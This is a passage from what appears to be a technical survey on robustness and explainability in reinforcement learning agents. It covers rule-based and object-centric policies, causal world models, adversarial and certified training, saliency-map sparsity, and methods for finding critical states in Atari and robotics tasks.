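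NUDGE then gives the best rules random weights and adjusts those weights with PPO. This is possible because the logic uses degrees of truth. "The enemy is close" may have a value of 0.3 instead of being true or false, so a small change in a rule's weight slightly changes the probability of an action. The rules describe the whole policy, and the degrees of truth also make it possible to explain a single action by calculating which facts affected it most.

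Delfosse and colleagues tested NUDGE agents on two Atari games and three new games that require reasoning about relations. They report that these agents did better than purely neural ones and coped well with different starting states and numbers of objects. The experiments therefore test variation in the task, but only kinds that suit rules about relations.

The search favours rules that agree with the network, so it can copy the network's shortcuts. If the network follows the opponent's paddle in Pong, for example, a rule about that paddle will score very well. Training the weights afterwards probably won't correct this, because the shortcut rule earns nearly the same reward as the intended one. A person could at least find the shortcut by reading the rules.

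### Mixing rules with a network

Rules work well for decisions such as "climb the ladder", but it is hard to write one for the exact moment to punch a monkey. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore combined a logic policy that works from objects with a neural policy that works from pixels:

π(s) = β × π_neural(pixels) + (1 − β) × π_logic(objects)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and changes with the situation. In Kangaroo, readable rules set β, giving the network more weight when a monkey or a coconut is close and the logic policy more weight when nothing is around. If β is 0.7, and the network assigns punching a probability of 0.9 while the logic policy assigns it 0.1, the agent punches with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

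GPT-4o wrote the rules from a description of the game, using a set of NUDGE rules as an example. It also wrote the short Python functions that compute how true a condition such as "close by" is. PPO then trained the rule weights and the neural policy together.

The table shows scores on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 100.

| Game | BlendRL | Pixel PPO | NUDGE | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
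| Kangaroo | 474.4 | 26.1 | 112.1 | 149.7 |
| Seaquest | 94.7 | 14.8 | −3.6 | 52.2 |
| Donkey Kong | 48.4 | 28.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

BlendRL scored highest in all three games, and it also beat four other methods. NUDGE's scores in Seaquest and Donkey Kong suggest that rules alone were not enough in those games. However, GPT-4o's rules for Kangaroo already included going to the ladder and climbing it, while the pixel agent had to learn this from reward. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the knowledge of the game that GPT-4o supplied. The scores are also hard to compare with those in the SCoBots study. The SCoBots' own Seaquest score works out at about 12 on this scale, not 52, so the two studies must have differed in training or in the human score they used.

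Shindo and colleagues also report that BlendRL agents are robust to changes in the environment. The agents are only partly explainable, however. A person can read why the kangaroo walks to the ladder and see when control passes to the network. But this happens when the kangaroo is in danger from a nearby monkey or coconut, and the network's pixel policy, which then decides most of the action, is as opaque as any other pixel policy.

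### Learning what causes what

An agent that reasons over objects and rules cannot separate two cues that always move together. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) write in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that "object-centric symbolic reasoning does not break up correlations" like the one in Pong. They propose learning the game's causal rules. An agent has a reason to watch the ball if it knows that the ball's path depends on the ball's own speed and not on where the opponent stands.

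Their tool, COMET, works backwards from the screen to the program that produces it:

1. It records a game along with the contents of the console's memory, and detects the objects in each frame.
2. It looks for a short equation that links each object property to a memory value. This search for equations is called symbolic regression. A typical result is "ball height = value A − 14".
3. It looks for an equation that describes how each of these values changes, such as "new A = A + B". If this brings in a new value, here B, it repeats the step for that value.
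4. GPT-4o labels the values. In this case it recognised B as the ball's vertical speed.

Dillies and colleagues tested COMET on one game each of Pong and Freeway, with about 8,000 steps per game. The links between memory and object properties matched annotations published by other researchers. The team checked many of the remaining equations by changing the memory directly. For example, when they set the ball's horizontal speed to zero, the ball moved straight up and down.

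COMET is designed to find causes, but it wrongly concluded that the opponent's speed in Pong equals the ball's vertical speed. In the actual program, the opponent compares its position with the ball's and moves towards it. The two speeds are almost always the same, a correlation that also misled the agents, and COMET's search is biased towards short equations, so it chose the wrong one.

An intervention would have exposed the error, since changing the ball's speed in memory doesn't directly change the opponent's. Dillies and colleagues plan to build such interventions into COMET. They did not train an agent with the models, so they have not tested whether a correct causal model would stop an agent from taking the shortcut. COMET also needs access to the program's internal memory, which is available in a simulator but not on a real road.

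### Absolute and relative positions

A list of objects usually gives positions on a fixed grid. In the game Asterix, a cauldron just to the right of the player then has different coordinates on every platform, and the agent has to learn to collect it separately in each place. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead describe every object from the point of view of one of them, the anchor:

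relative position = object's position − anchor's position

They do the same with velocities. If the whole scene moves by c, then c is added to both positions and cancels out, so the agent's input stays the same.

They trained five kinds of agent on 13 Atari games, with 40 million frames and five runs each. To process objects, they used either a fully connected network or a transformer, which treats the objects as a set. The first column of results shows performance in normal games, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The other columns show how much of that performance the agents lost under changes they had never trained on. "Shifted" means the whole scene moved on the screen, and "modified" means a HackAtari variant. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the results.

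| Agent | Normal score | Loss when shifted | Loss when modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| Ordinary network, absolute positions | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Ordinary network, relative positions | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |

These results suggest that representing a scene as objects does not by itself make an agent robust. With absolute positions, both object-centric agents lost much more performance than the pixel agent in the modified games, and they also scored lower in the normal games. Using relative positions removed most of the loss. The good results for shifted scenes are mathematically guaranteed, and the small losses there are random variation.

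The type of network also matters. When Derstroff and colleagues changed the order of the objects in the list, the ordinary networks lost 85% to 93% of their performance with either kind of position, while the transformers lost almost none. An ordinary network depends on each object being in its usual place in the list, so the agent can fail even though nothing in the game has changed.

The pixel agent's loss of only 7% is surprising given how badly pixel agents did in the earlier HackAtari experiments. Differences in the games and variants may explain part of the discrepancy. The average may also hide failures because it discards the lowest quarter of the results, so an agent that collapses in a few games can still have a good average.

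Relative positions do not remove the Pong shortcut either, because the SCoBots' faulty rule was based on a relative position, the gap between the paddles. Relative positions make the agent ignore where the scene is on the screen, but they do not favor one object over another.

Performance depends heavily on the choice of anchor. In Tag, a simple game in which the agent has to catch a moving target, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target. It made only 1.4 with a fixed landmark, 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object, and 1.8 when given absolute positions. Derstroff and colleagues chose the anchors by hand and assumed perfect object detection, so the method, like SCoBots, depends on human choices and accurate detection.

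### Finding objects without labels

Outside Atari, an agent usually has to find the objects in the image. Some neural networks can learn to do this without labels by dividing a scene into slots, each meant to describe one object. Researchers often combine slots with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after an action. The agent can then plan by comparing predicted outcomes, or train on experience simulated by the model.

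An accurate model of the objects in a scene doesn't guarantee that an agent will act well. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) trained DLPWM, a world model that gives each object a position, size and appearance. The training scenes showed a robot arm with objects in seven combinations of shape and colour. DLPWM reproduced images of two new combinations as accurately as images of the original seven, and by most measures more accurately than DreamerV3, a leading model that does not separate objects.

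But agents using DLPWM did worse than those using DreamerV3 when trained to lift a cube. The DLPWM agents learned to reach the cube but had trouble gripping and lifting it. Ferraro and colleagues looked at 39 moments when the arm touched the object and found that the object's description began to change before contact, when the arm was merely close. The policy therefore received unreliable information just when it had to grip. The researchers suspect that this caused the failure, but they haven't tested a remedy, and there were only two training runs. They also tested the policies only on the standard cube, so it's unknown whether the agents would have coped with new objects.

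Other object-centric models do support good policies. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, report that their agent, STICA, beat leading agents on Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks with obstacles, and on a benchmark for object-centric agents. STICA estimates which objects matter for the next action and gives them more weight. They call this causality-aware, but explain that they mean dependence between parts of the network's input and its output, not causes in the usual sense. In Pong, such a method could give a large weight to the opponent's paddle, because the agent's action would depend on it. The comparison also measured performance on the benchmark tasks, not robustness to changes.

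The most direct test of robustness is in Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), *Better Slots, Better Worlds*. It compares three world models, which the researchers gave the same planning method:

- **SlotContrast-WM** divides the scene into objects. It starts from the output of DINOv3, an image network trained beforehand on other data, and leaves that network unchanged.
- **DINO-WM** uses the output of an earlier version of the same image network, also unchanged, but doesn't separate objects.
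- **LeWM** learns its own description of the image from the task data and compresses the whole scene into one list of numbers.

In PushT, the main task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The experimenters trained the models on one version of the scene, then changed one thing at a time. When the objects had new colours, SlotContrast-WM lost the least performance, DINO-WM lost a moderate amount, and LeWM collapsed. A new background colour hurt all three, LeWM the most. In a second task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, SlotContrast-WM and DINO-WM did about equally well under every change. That task is a less sensitive test, because even random actions succeed 48% of the time.

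Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that the pretrained image network is probably the main source of robustness to changes in appearance, since the model without separate objects had most of the same benefit. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause because LeWM, unlike DINO-WM, both learns its own image features and compresses the scene into a single description. The study also didn't include a model with slots but no pretrained network, which would show how much the objects contribute by themselves.

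Separating objects well did help the agents to plan, even if it contributed less to robustness than the pretrained features did. Across versions of the slot network from different stages of its training, success in PushT rose with the quality of the slots, with a correlation of 0.96 on one measure and 0.94 on another. The gains levelled off once the slots were good.

All three models failed in PushT when the shape of the agent or the block changed. A new shape changes where the block makes contact and how it turns, and recognising the block as a separate object isn't enough to predict that movement correctly. A model can ignore a new colour because it doesn't affect how the block moves.

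## Training against worst cases, and what it does to explanations

Relative positions and pretrained image features make an agent more robust by changing the input to its policy. A designer can also keep the same input and change the training objective, so that the agent practises under bad conditions before it faces them in use.

### The worst-case objective

Ordinary training maximises the expected return in a single environment. For robust training, the designer first states a set U of environments that the agent should withstand, such as every version of a task in which a robot weighs between half and twice its normal weight. If J(π, e) is the expected return of policy π in environment e, the objective is

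maximise over π: min over e in U of J(π, e)

A policy's score is therefore its return in whichever environment suits it least. Suppose that training could produce either of these two policies (the numbers are invented):

| Policy | Return in the normal environment | Return in the worst environment in U |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 60 |

Ordinary training favours A because its nominal score is 100, compared with 80 for B. Robust training favours B because its worst-case score is 60, compared with 20 for A. Choosing B lowers nominal performance by 20 points and raises worst-case performance by 40.

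B earns more on average only if the worst environment comes up in more than a third of episodes. If that share is p and the other episodes are normal, A averages 100 − 80p and B averages 80 − 20p. When the worst environment is rarer, B may still be the better choice if a return of 20 means a wrecked robot.

The result depends heavily on U, the set of conditions over which the worst case is taken. If U includes conditions that no policy can survive, all policies have the same worst case and the objective ranks them equally. If U is too narrow, it leaves out the changes that matter. In Pong, for example, a set that contains only slightly altered images never includes an opponent that stands still, so an agent that follows the opponent's paddle could do very well on that objective.

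Researchers often search for the worst environment by training an opponent alongside the agent. *RAISE* (2026), from the University of Tsukuba, builds on a version in which the opponent interferes with the agent's actions. The simulator carries out the mixture

(1 − α) × agent's action + α × opponent's action

With α = 0.1, if the agent pushes right with force 1 and the opponent pushes left with force 1, the resulting force is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the right. The agent learns to raise the return and the opponent learns to lower it. Training them this way doesn't guarantee the best worst-case policy, and an opponent that learns poorly will make the agent seem more robust than it is.

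### Varying the conditions at random

Domain randomisation is a simpler method that needs no opponent. Each training episode randomly varies conditions such as camera angle, brightness or robot weight, and the agent learns to maximise its average return across them. Some agents trained this way in simulation have worked on real robots without further training.

An average can hide a bad worst case, which is why *RAISE* describes randomisation as hard to apply where safety is critical. If 10% of the training episodes use the bad environment from the example above, A averages 92 and B averages 78. Randomisation then favours A, even though A's performance still collapses in that environment.

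The two objectives favour different policies here because neither policy is best everywhere. In CoinRun, by contrast, going to the coin works wherever the coin is, so moving it in some levels helped. Randomisation works best when one policy works everywhere and the designer knows what to vary.

Schott and colleagues also describe methods that don't target a particular disturbance, such as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2022 that this method solves a certain class of robust reinforcement-learning problems. Schott and colleagues consider such methods suitable for smooth uncertainty in the environment, but not usually for abrupt, deliberate attacks.

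### Training against altered observations

In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial formulation, which covers changes to what the agent sees. When the game's true state is s, the agent receives an altered version ŝ from a set B(s), which contains every image within a small distance of the original. Usually no pixel may differ by more than a radius ε. The game itself continues from s.

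SA-DDQN, one of the two robust methods in Korkmaz's Atari tests, is based on this formulation. As Korkmaz describes it, training minimises the usual DQN prediction error plus a penalty:

R(s) = max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

Here a* is the action with the highest value in the unaltered state. The inner part searches for the altered image in which some other action's value is highest relative to that of a*.

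Suppose that in a clean Pong frame "up" is worth 5 and "down" 3, but in the worst altered frame "up" is worth 3.5 and "down" 4.2. The agent would switch to "down", and the penalty is the difference, 0.7. Training adjusts the network until "up" stays ahead in every altered frame. The constant c caps the lead that training rewards. With c = 1, widening a lead of 0.5 still lowers the penalty, but widening it beyond 1 does not.

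Finding the true worst image is hard because thousands of pixels can change at once. Many methods approximate it by following the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel changes. This image may be less damaging than the true worst case, so an agent that withstands it is not guaranteed to withstand the worst case.

### Certified training

Certified methods calculate limits on the network's output that hold for every image within the radius. RADIAL, the other robust method that Korkmaz tested, uses interval bound propagation. This technique replaces each pixel with a range of possible values and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer to get upper and lower limits on the value of each action.

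In the Pong frame above, the value of "up" might lie between 4 and 6, and that of "down" between 1.5 and 4.5. The ranges overlap by 0.5, so some altered frame might make "down" look better. RADIAL penalises this overlap. The actions' ordinary values differ by 2, and RADIAL adds half of that difference to the overlap as a safety margin, giving 1.5. It then multiplies the result by the full difference, giving a penalty of 3, so that confusing two actions counts for more when they differ more in value.

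If the lower limit for "up" exceeds the upper limit for "down", no change within the radius can alter the choice in that frame. But interval limits tend to be too wide, so an agent may be stable in a state where the method can't prove it.

A certificate of this kind shows that the action stays the same under any change within the radius, but it doesn't show that the action is good. It also doesn't cover changes outside the radius, which can look small. For example, if the radius allows each pixel to change by at most one brightness level out of 255, the certificate doesn't cover shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel. At the edge of a white ball on a black background, that shift changes some pixels by the full 255 levels.

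### What robustness costs in ordinary performance

Image classifiers give a clear measure of the price. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained the same networks in the ordinary way and with adversarial training, in which each training image receives a small change designed to raise the error. They then measured accuracy on clean images and on deliberately altered ones:

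| Data set | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Altered, ordinary training | Altered, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 89.9% | 79.9% | 9.5% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 90.9% | 80.5% | 4.8% | 54.3% |
| ImageNette (larger photos) | 96.3% | 70.8% | 1.6% | 12.2% |

On FMNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks lost about 10 points of accuracy on clean images and gained about 50 or more on altered ones. On ImageNette, they lost 25.5 points and gained only 10.6. The accuracy on altered images is only an estimate of the worst case, since a stronger search might find changes that cause more errors.

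How much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy depends on the perturbation radius. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* that clean accuracy was about the same after training with a small radius as after ordinary training.

The RAISE experiments compared two action-robust methods with ordinary DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, on three simulated robots that swim, hop and walk. The researchers tested the agents under 121 combinations of robot mass and friction, only one of which was used in training. Ordinary DDPG had the lowest average return on every robot, so training against disturbed actions also helped when the dynamics changed.

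That comparison is weaker evidence about the worst case than it appears. The scores are averages over 121 combinations, not worst-case scores, and for each method the researchers kept the saved policy that did well in the largest number of those same combinations. The results therefore show how well each method can perform when the policy is chosen using the test conditions.

### Korkmaz's objection

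Korkmaz objects that training against small pixel changes can make an agent perform worse than ordinary training does. The tests included the four changes already described for BankHeist, a change of perspective, and image compression artefacts.

Korkmaz first applied all six changes to ordinary agents in five Atari games (BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot) and compared the damage with that of an optimised attack. The simple changes often did as much harm or more. In JamesBond, altered brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91, against 0.45 for the attack. They also altered the image less on a scale designed to match human perception (a distance of 0.011, against 0.262). Korkmaz concluded that harmful changes are common and that finding them doesn't require a search. However, Korkmaz set the strength of the simple changes separately for each game, and the attack looks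 for the smallest change that alters an action, which isn't necessarily the one that lowers the score most.

The comparison with SA-DDQN and RADIAL gave mixed results in BankHeist. In Pong, where 1 again means total collapse, the impacts were:

| Change to the image | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |
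| Perspective | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Nearly every agent's performance collapsed, so the table is weak evidence about which training is better. The ordinary agent's largest advantage is under compression, where it still loses, with a score of −19.4 instead of −21. The largest difference in the table is under blur, and it favours the robust agents.

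Korkmaz's main evidence comes from varying the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made only the adversarially trained agent collapse. The settings in the table added 40 and also raised the contrast. The milder range is more informative, since a robust agent should at least cope with a change that an ordinary agent can handle.

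Korkmaz suggests that spatial frequency, the fineness of the patterns in an image, explains the collapse. Optimised attacks mostly add fine patterns, whereas changes in brightness and perspective alter broad ones. An agent trained only against fine patterns might become more sensitive to broad ones. Measurements in Riverraid confirm that the attacks and the other changes affect different frequencies, but they don't show that this difference caused the collapse. Testing the explanation would require training agents against broad patterns and checking whether they become more sensitive to fine ones.

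Adding 20 to every pixel can take the image far outside the radius the certificates cover, so the result doesn't contradict them. It does count against the broader belief that an agent trained to withstand the worst small changes must also cope with gentler-looking ones. The 2017 experiments with pole-balancing and similar tasks give that belief some support, because training against attacks on observations also helped with altered physics.

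Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) repeat the objection in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*. Since complete robustness may be unattainable, they propose detecting altered observations instead. Their method measures how sharply the agent's loss curves around each observation and flags observations where this curvature differs too much from normal play. The paper extends earlier work by one of the same researchers, so it is not an independent check of the original finding. Detection also doesn't settle what the agent should do after an observation is flagged.

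### Why saliency maps become sparser

Adversarial training also changes the explanations people can get from a network. The evidence comes mainly from image classifiers, not agents. The saliency maps in these experiments are computed from the gradient of the classifier's score rather than by blurring patches, so a pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would alter the score a lot.

Several groups had noticed that these maps look noisy after ordinary training, but sparse after adversarial training, with most of the brightness on few pixels. A short calculation shows why this might happen. Let g be the gradient of the loss, with one entry for each pixel. A small change δ raises the loss by about g · δ. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the most harmful choice raises every pixel with a positive entry by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative entry by ε. The loss then rises by

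ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + |g₃| + …) = ε‖g‖₁

With g = (3, −2, 0) and ε = 0.1, the increase is 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 0) = 0.5. Minimising the worst-case loss is therefore roughly the same as minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the L1 norm ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of g's entries.

An L1 penalty favours solutions with many zero weights. Suppose a classifier can use two cues to tell cats from dogs. The first cue changes by 2 between the animals and the second by 1. The score has to change by 4, so the weights must satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 4. Using only the first cue, with weights (2, 0), gives an L1 norm of 2. Using both, with weights (1.6, 0.8), gives 2.4, so the penalty favours dropping the weaker cue. A penalty on the sum of squares would favour using both, since 1.6² + 0.8² = 3.2 is less than 2² = 4.

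Lunk and colleagues proved a more rigorous version in October 2026 for classifiers with two classes and one hidden layer. They studied a close variant of adversarial training that also penalises large weights. As the data and the network grow and the radius shrinks at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible error. Among all such classifiers, training selects one that minimises

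average of ‖∇f‖₁ over the data + α × complexity of f

where f is the classifier's score, ∇f is its gradient with respect to the image, and α is the relative strength of the weight penalty.

The proof doesn't cover deep networks, so Lunk and colleagues ran experiments on them. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, adversarial training reduced the average L1 norm of the gradients and made them sparser. One of their sparsity measures counts the entries below a fixed threshold, and that count would rise even if all entries only shrank. They therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, and found the same trend.

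They also trained networks with a perturbation limit that restricted the sum of the squared pixel changes instead of the change to each pixel. With this limit, the formula no longer produces an L1 penalty, and Hoyer sparsity did not increase. It also did not increase with the weight penalty alone. This is good evidence that the L1 penalty, rather than robust training in general, makes the maps sparse.

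A sparse saliency map can still highlight the wrong cues. The penalty favours the stronger signal, whether or not that signal is what the task is about. In Pong, the opponent's paddle may be a stronger signal than the flickering ball, so a network trained with this penalty might rely on the paddle alone and have a cleaner saliency map. This follows from the formula, but these classifier experiments did not test it.

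### Sparser but less stable

A useful explanation should also change little when the input and the network's output change little. In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues reported that adversarial training can make explanations less stable in this sense. They measured the sparsity of explanation maps with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels are equally bright and close to 1 if a few pixels have all the brightness. They also measured relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the classifier's outputs; lower values are better.

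| Data set | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarial | Instability, ordinary | Instability, adversarial | Instability, adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less stable on all three data sets. The same was true with Integrated Gradients, a second gradient-based method. But when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images, the maps of the adversarially trained networks changed less than those of the ordinary ones.

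The two findings are compatible because stability is measured relative to the outputs. Adversarial training makes the outputs steadier, so a small change in the map counts for more, which may explain part of the apparent loss of stability.

To improve the results in the last column, Bhusal and colleagues added a block that smooths the network's internal representation of the image. It helped on FMNIST and ImageNette but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, and the maps remained less stable than after ordinary training. Participants in a 65-person study rated the smoothed maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings, like those of the motorway explanations in the ACTER study, don't show that people understood the network better.

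### What happens to an agent's sensitive pixels

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured gradients in Atari agents trained ordinarily and with SA-DDQN. For each state, the method calculates a gradient g, the change to the pixels that would most quickly reduce the probability of the agent's preferred action. It then combines the gradients from ten episodes into the single direction that best matches them all, which is the leading eigenvector of the average of ggᵀ. This direction has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image.

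In the SA-DDQN agents, the sensitive pixels were concentrated in smaller, separate areas. This looks like the sparsity found in classifiers, although Korkmaz shows it in pictures and gives no sparsity score. The areas had also moved to other parts of the screen, so robust training had changed where the agent was vulnerable without removing the vulnerability. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the gradient varied much more from state to state than in ordinary agents, with sudden peaks, so a sensitivity map from a state with a small gradient could be a poor guide to the next state.

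Korkmaz also measured how much of the sensitive pattern remains after the image is altered. A score of 1 means the pattern from the altered game captures the original sensitivities as well as the original pattern does, and 0 means it captures none of them.

| Change to the image | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a second run) | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
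| Compression artefacts | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Perspective | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Most changes reduced the score sharply, so a map made under normal conditions may not describe the agent once conditions change. In Pong, even two unaltered runs agreed only to 0.49. But the score can also fall when the agent still uses the same cues, because rotation moves every object to different pixels and an agent that plays worse after a change visits different states.

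### Explaining why an agent is cautious

A robust policy can be puzzling to watch because it prepares for disturbances that may never occur. *RAISE* explains such behaviour by answering "Why action a instead of action b?" in terms of separate rewards.

The researchers tested it in Cliffworld, where an agent has to reach a goal between two cliffs. Falling costs 150 points and reaching the goal earns 20, with a small penalty at each step for distance from the goal. The network predicts a separate return Q_c for each of these components. *RAISE* then compares the two actions while the trained opponent interferes with both in the same way:

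Δ_c = [Q_c(a, disturbed) − Q_c(b, disturbed)] / sum of the absolute differences over all components

Here a is the robust agent's action and b is what an ordinary DDPG agent would do. The explanation is the smallest set of gains that outweighs all the losses. At the start, the difference for the cliff component was 0.92, so the explanation was safety. The robust agent did begin with a detour around the cliff. Halfway along the ordinary agent's route, the differences were −0.27 for the cliff, 0.66 for the goal and 0.07 for distance. The explanation there was just "goal", because the gain for the goal alone outweighed the loss for the cliff.

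When the researchers left out the disturbance, the explanation changed in three of the five states they examined. Halfway along the robust agent's route, the explanation was about the cliff instead of the goal. In the two states near the goal, no explanation was possible, because the ordinary agent's action looked better on every component. An explanation that assumes normal conditions can make a robust agent's choice seem pointless.

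These examples show that the disturbance affects the explanation, but they don't establish that the new explanation is faithful. The researchers say the explanation for the state halfway along the ordinary route may be right, or the network's predictions may be wrong because the robust agent never visited that state in training.

The network's predictions also disagreed with the policy fairly often. Along the robust agent's paths, with varying amounts of noise added to its actions, the predicted total return favoured the ordinary agent's action in 35% to 45% of states. In 70% to 85% of these cases, the two actions were almost equal in value. In the rest, roughly 5% to 14% of all states, the predictions clearly contradicted the choice they were supposed to explain.

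A more controlled test forced the agent's comparison action to point either towards the cliff or away from it. In the area above the cliff, safety was the main reason in 61.9% of the explained states when the comparison action led towards the edge, but in only 16.7% when it led away. Sensible explanations should differ in this way, although the test measures agreement with human expectations more than faithfulness.

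When the researchers also doubled the mass of Hopper, the one-legged hopping robot, the ordinary agent fell and the robust one stayed upright. Just before the fall, the difference in the component for staying upright was 0.78 (standard deviation 0.14 over five starts). The researchers also say the robust agent sacrificed energy efficiency, but that difference was only −0.04 (standard deviation 0.25), so the data don't support a consistent trade-off.

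### Saliency when the image is under attack

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined how the saliency maps of four world-model agents from the Dreamer family change when someone tampers with the agents' input. The agents had not been adversarially trained, so the results concern the effect of altered images, not of robust training.

The agents first performed 20 simulated control tasks under perturbations of increasing strength. Averaged over these strengths, they kept 60% to 82% of their normal performance on the ten DeepMind Control Suite tasks when the perturbations were random, but only 30% to 42% when the perturbations were chosen to disrupt the world model's predictions. R2-Dreamer was the most robust on average and Dreamer-Pro the least.

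For the saliency analysis, Zhang and colleagues took a single frame from Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. They covered small patches of the image and recorded how much the agent's action changed. The table shows the share of total saliency that fell on the target. Figures for the attacked case are averages over five kinds of attack.

| Agent | Share on target, clean image | Share on target, attacked image |
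|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Dreamer | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Dreamer-Pro | 3.7% | 2.8% |

The share of the saliency on the target is normally low, because the target takes up little of the image and the agent also needs to see its arm. Under attack, this share fell in all four agents, even though the image looked almost the same to a person. The centre of the saliency moved away from the target in two agents and towards it in the other two.

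Ranking the four agents by how much their saliency maps focused on the target would have put the least robust one first. Dreamer-Pro had the largest share of saliency on the target and lost the smallest proportion of that share, but it had the lowest returns under attack. R2-Dreamer had the highest returns, even though its share was the smallest and fell by the largest proportion. Four agents and one frame can't establish a general pattern, and Zhang and colleagues treat the maps only as supporting evidence.

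## Using explanations to find and repair weaknesses

Worst-case training prepares an agent for every change within a stated limit. A more targeted approach is to find the states that decide the outcome, work out why a trained agent fails in them, and then either retrain it from those states or override its actions. Delfosse and colleagues did something similar when they removed the opponent from their Pong agents' input, but they had a decision tree to read. With a large network and episodes of a thousand steps, even finding those states is difficult.

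### Finding the moments that matter

In Pong, the critical states, where the choice of action strongly affects the return, come just before the ball reaches the paddle. The paddle's moves matter little while the ball is moving away.

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions from the similarity between cases, to recorded episodes. They used it to predict an episode's final reward and show which steps contributed most to it. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) does something similar with a network that predicts returns from video. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) point out in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that methods like these depend on the recordings. They can reveal little about states that the recordings don't contain.

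*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies an agent's critical steps by replacing some of its actions with random ones. At each step, a second network, the mask, either lets the agent's action go ahead or substitutes a random one. The mask is trained to replace actions without changing the agent's final reward. If a random action does no harm at a given step, that step wasn't critical.

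The same group later simplified the training. In the version that Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, describe, the mask's reward at each step is

R′ = R + α × m

where R is the game's ordinary reward, m is 1 if a random action replaces the agent's and 0 otherwise, and α is a small bonus. While the ball is far away, a random move costs nothing and earns α. Just before the ball arrives, a random move might halve the chance of winning the point, which costs far more than α. The mask therefore learns to leave the agent's action alone there. A state's importance is the probability that it does so. This version took 16.8% less time to train on average.

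To check the mask's faithfulness, the researchers took the stretch of an episode with the highest average importance, made the agent act randomly there, and measured the change in reward, d. The score is

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the episode. If a tenth of the episode accounts for half of the possible change, the score is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6. The two versions of the mask had similar scores, and both beat a random choice of steps. *StateMask* reports higher fidelity than existing explainers, which suggests that it has overtaken EDGE on this measure. The measure suits masks, however, because it makes the same intervention that they trained with. It also tests only whether a moment matters, not which cue the agent was using at the time.

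### Critical states and mistakes

The simplified mask relies on the assumption that a random action is never better, on average, than the agent's own. This assumption is reasonable in most states a trained agent encounters, but it fails where the agent makes a bad mistake.

Suppose a driving agent chooses an action worth 2 in a state where a random action is worth 5 on average. Replacing the agent's action raises the return and earns the bonus, so the mask learns to replace it, and the state counts as unimportant. The original objective of keeping the return unchanged should handle this case better, because replacing a bad action also changes the return. The simplified mask is therefore best at finding states where the agent's action is better than a random one.

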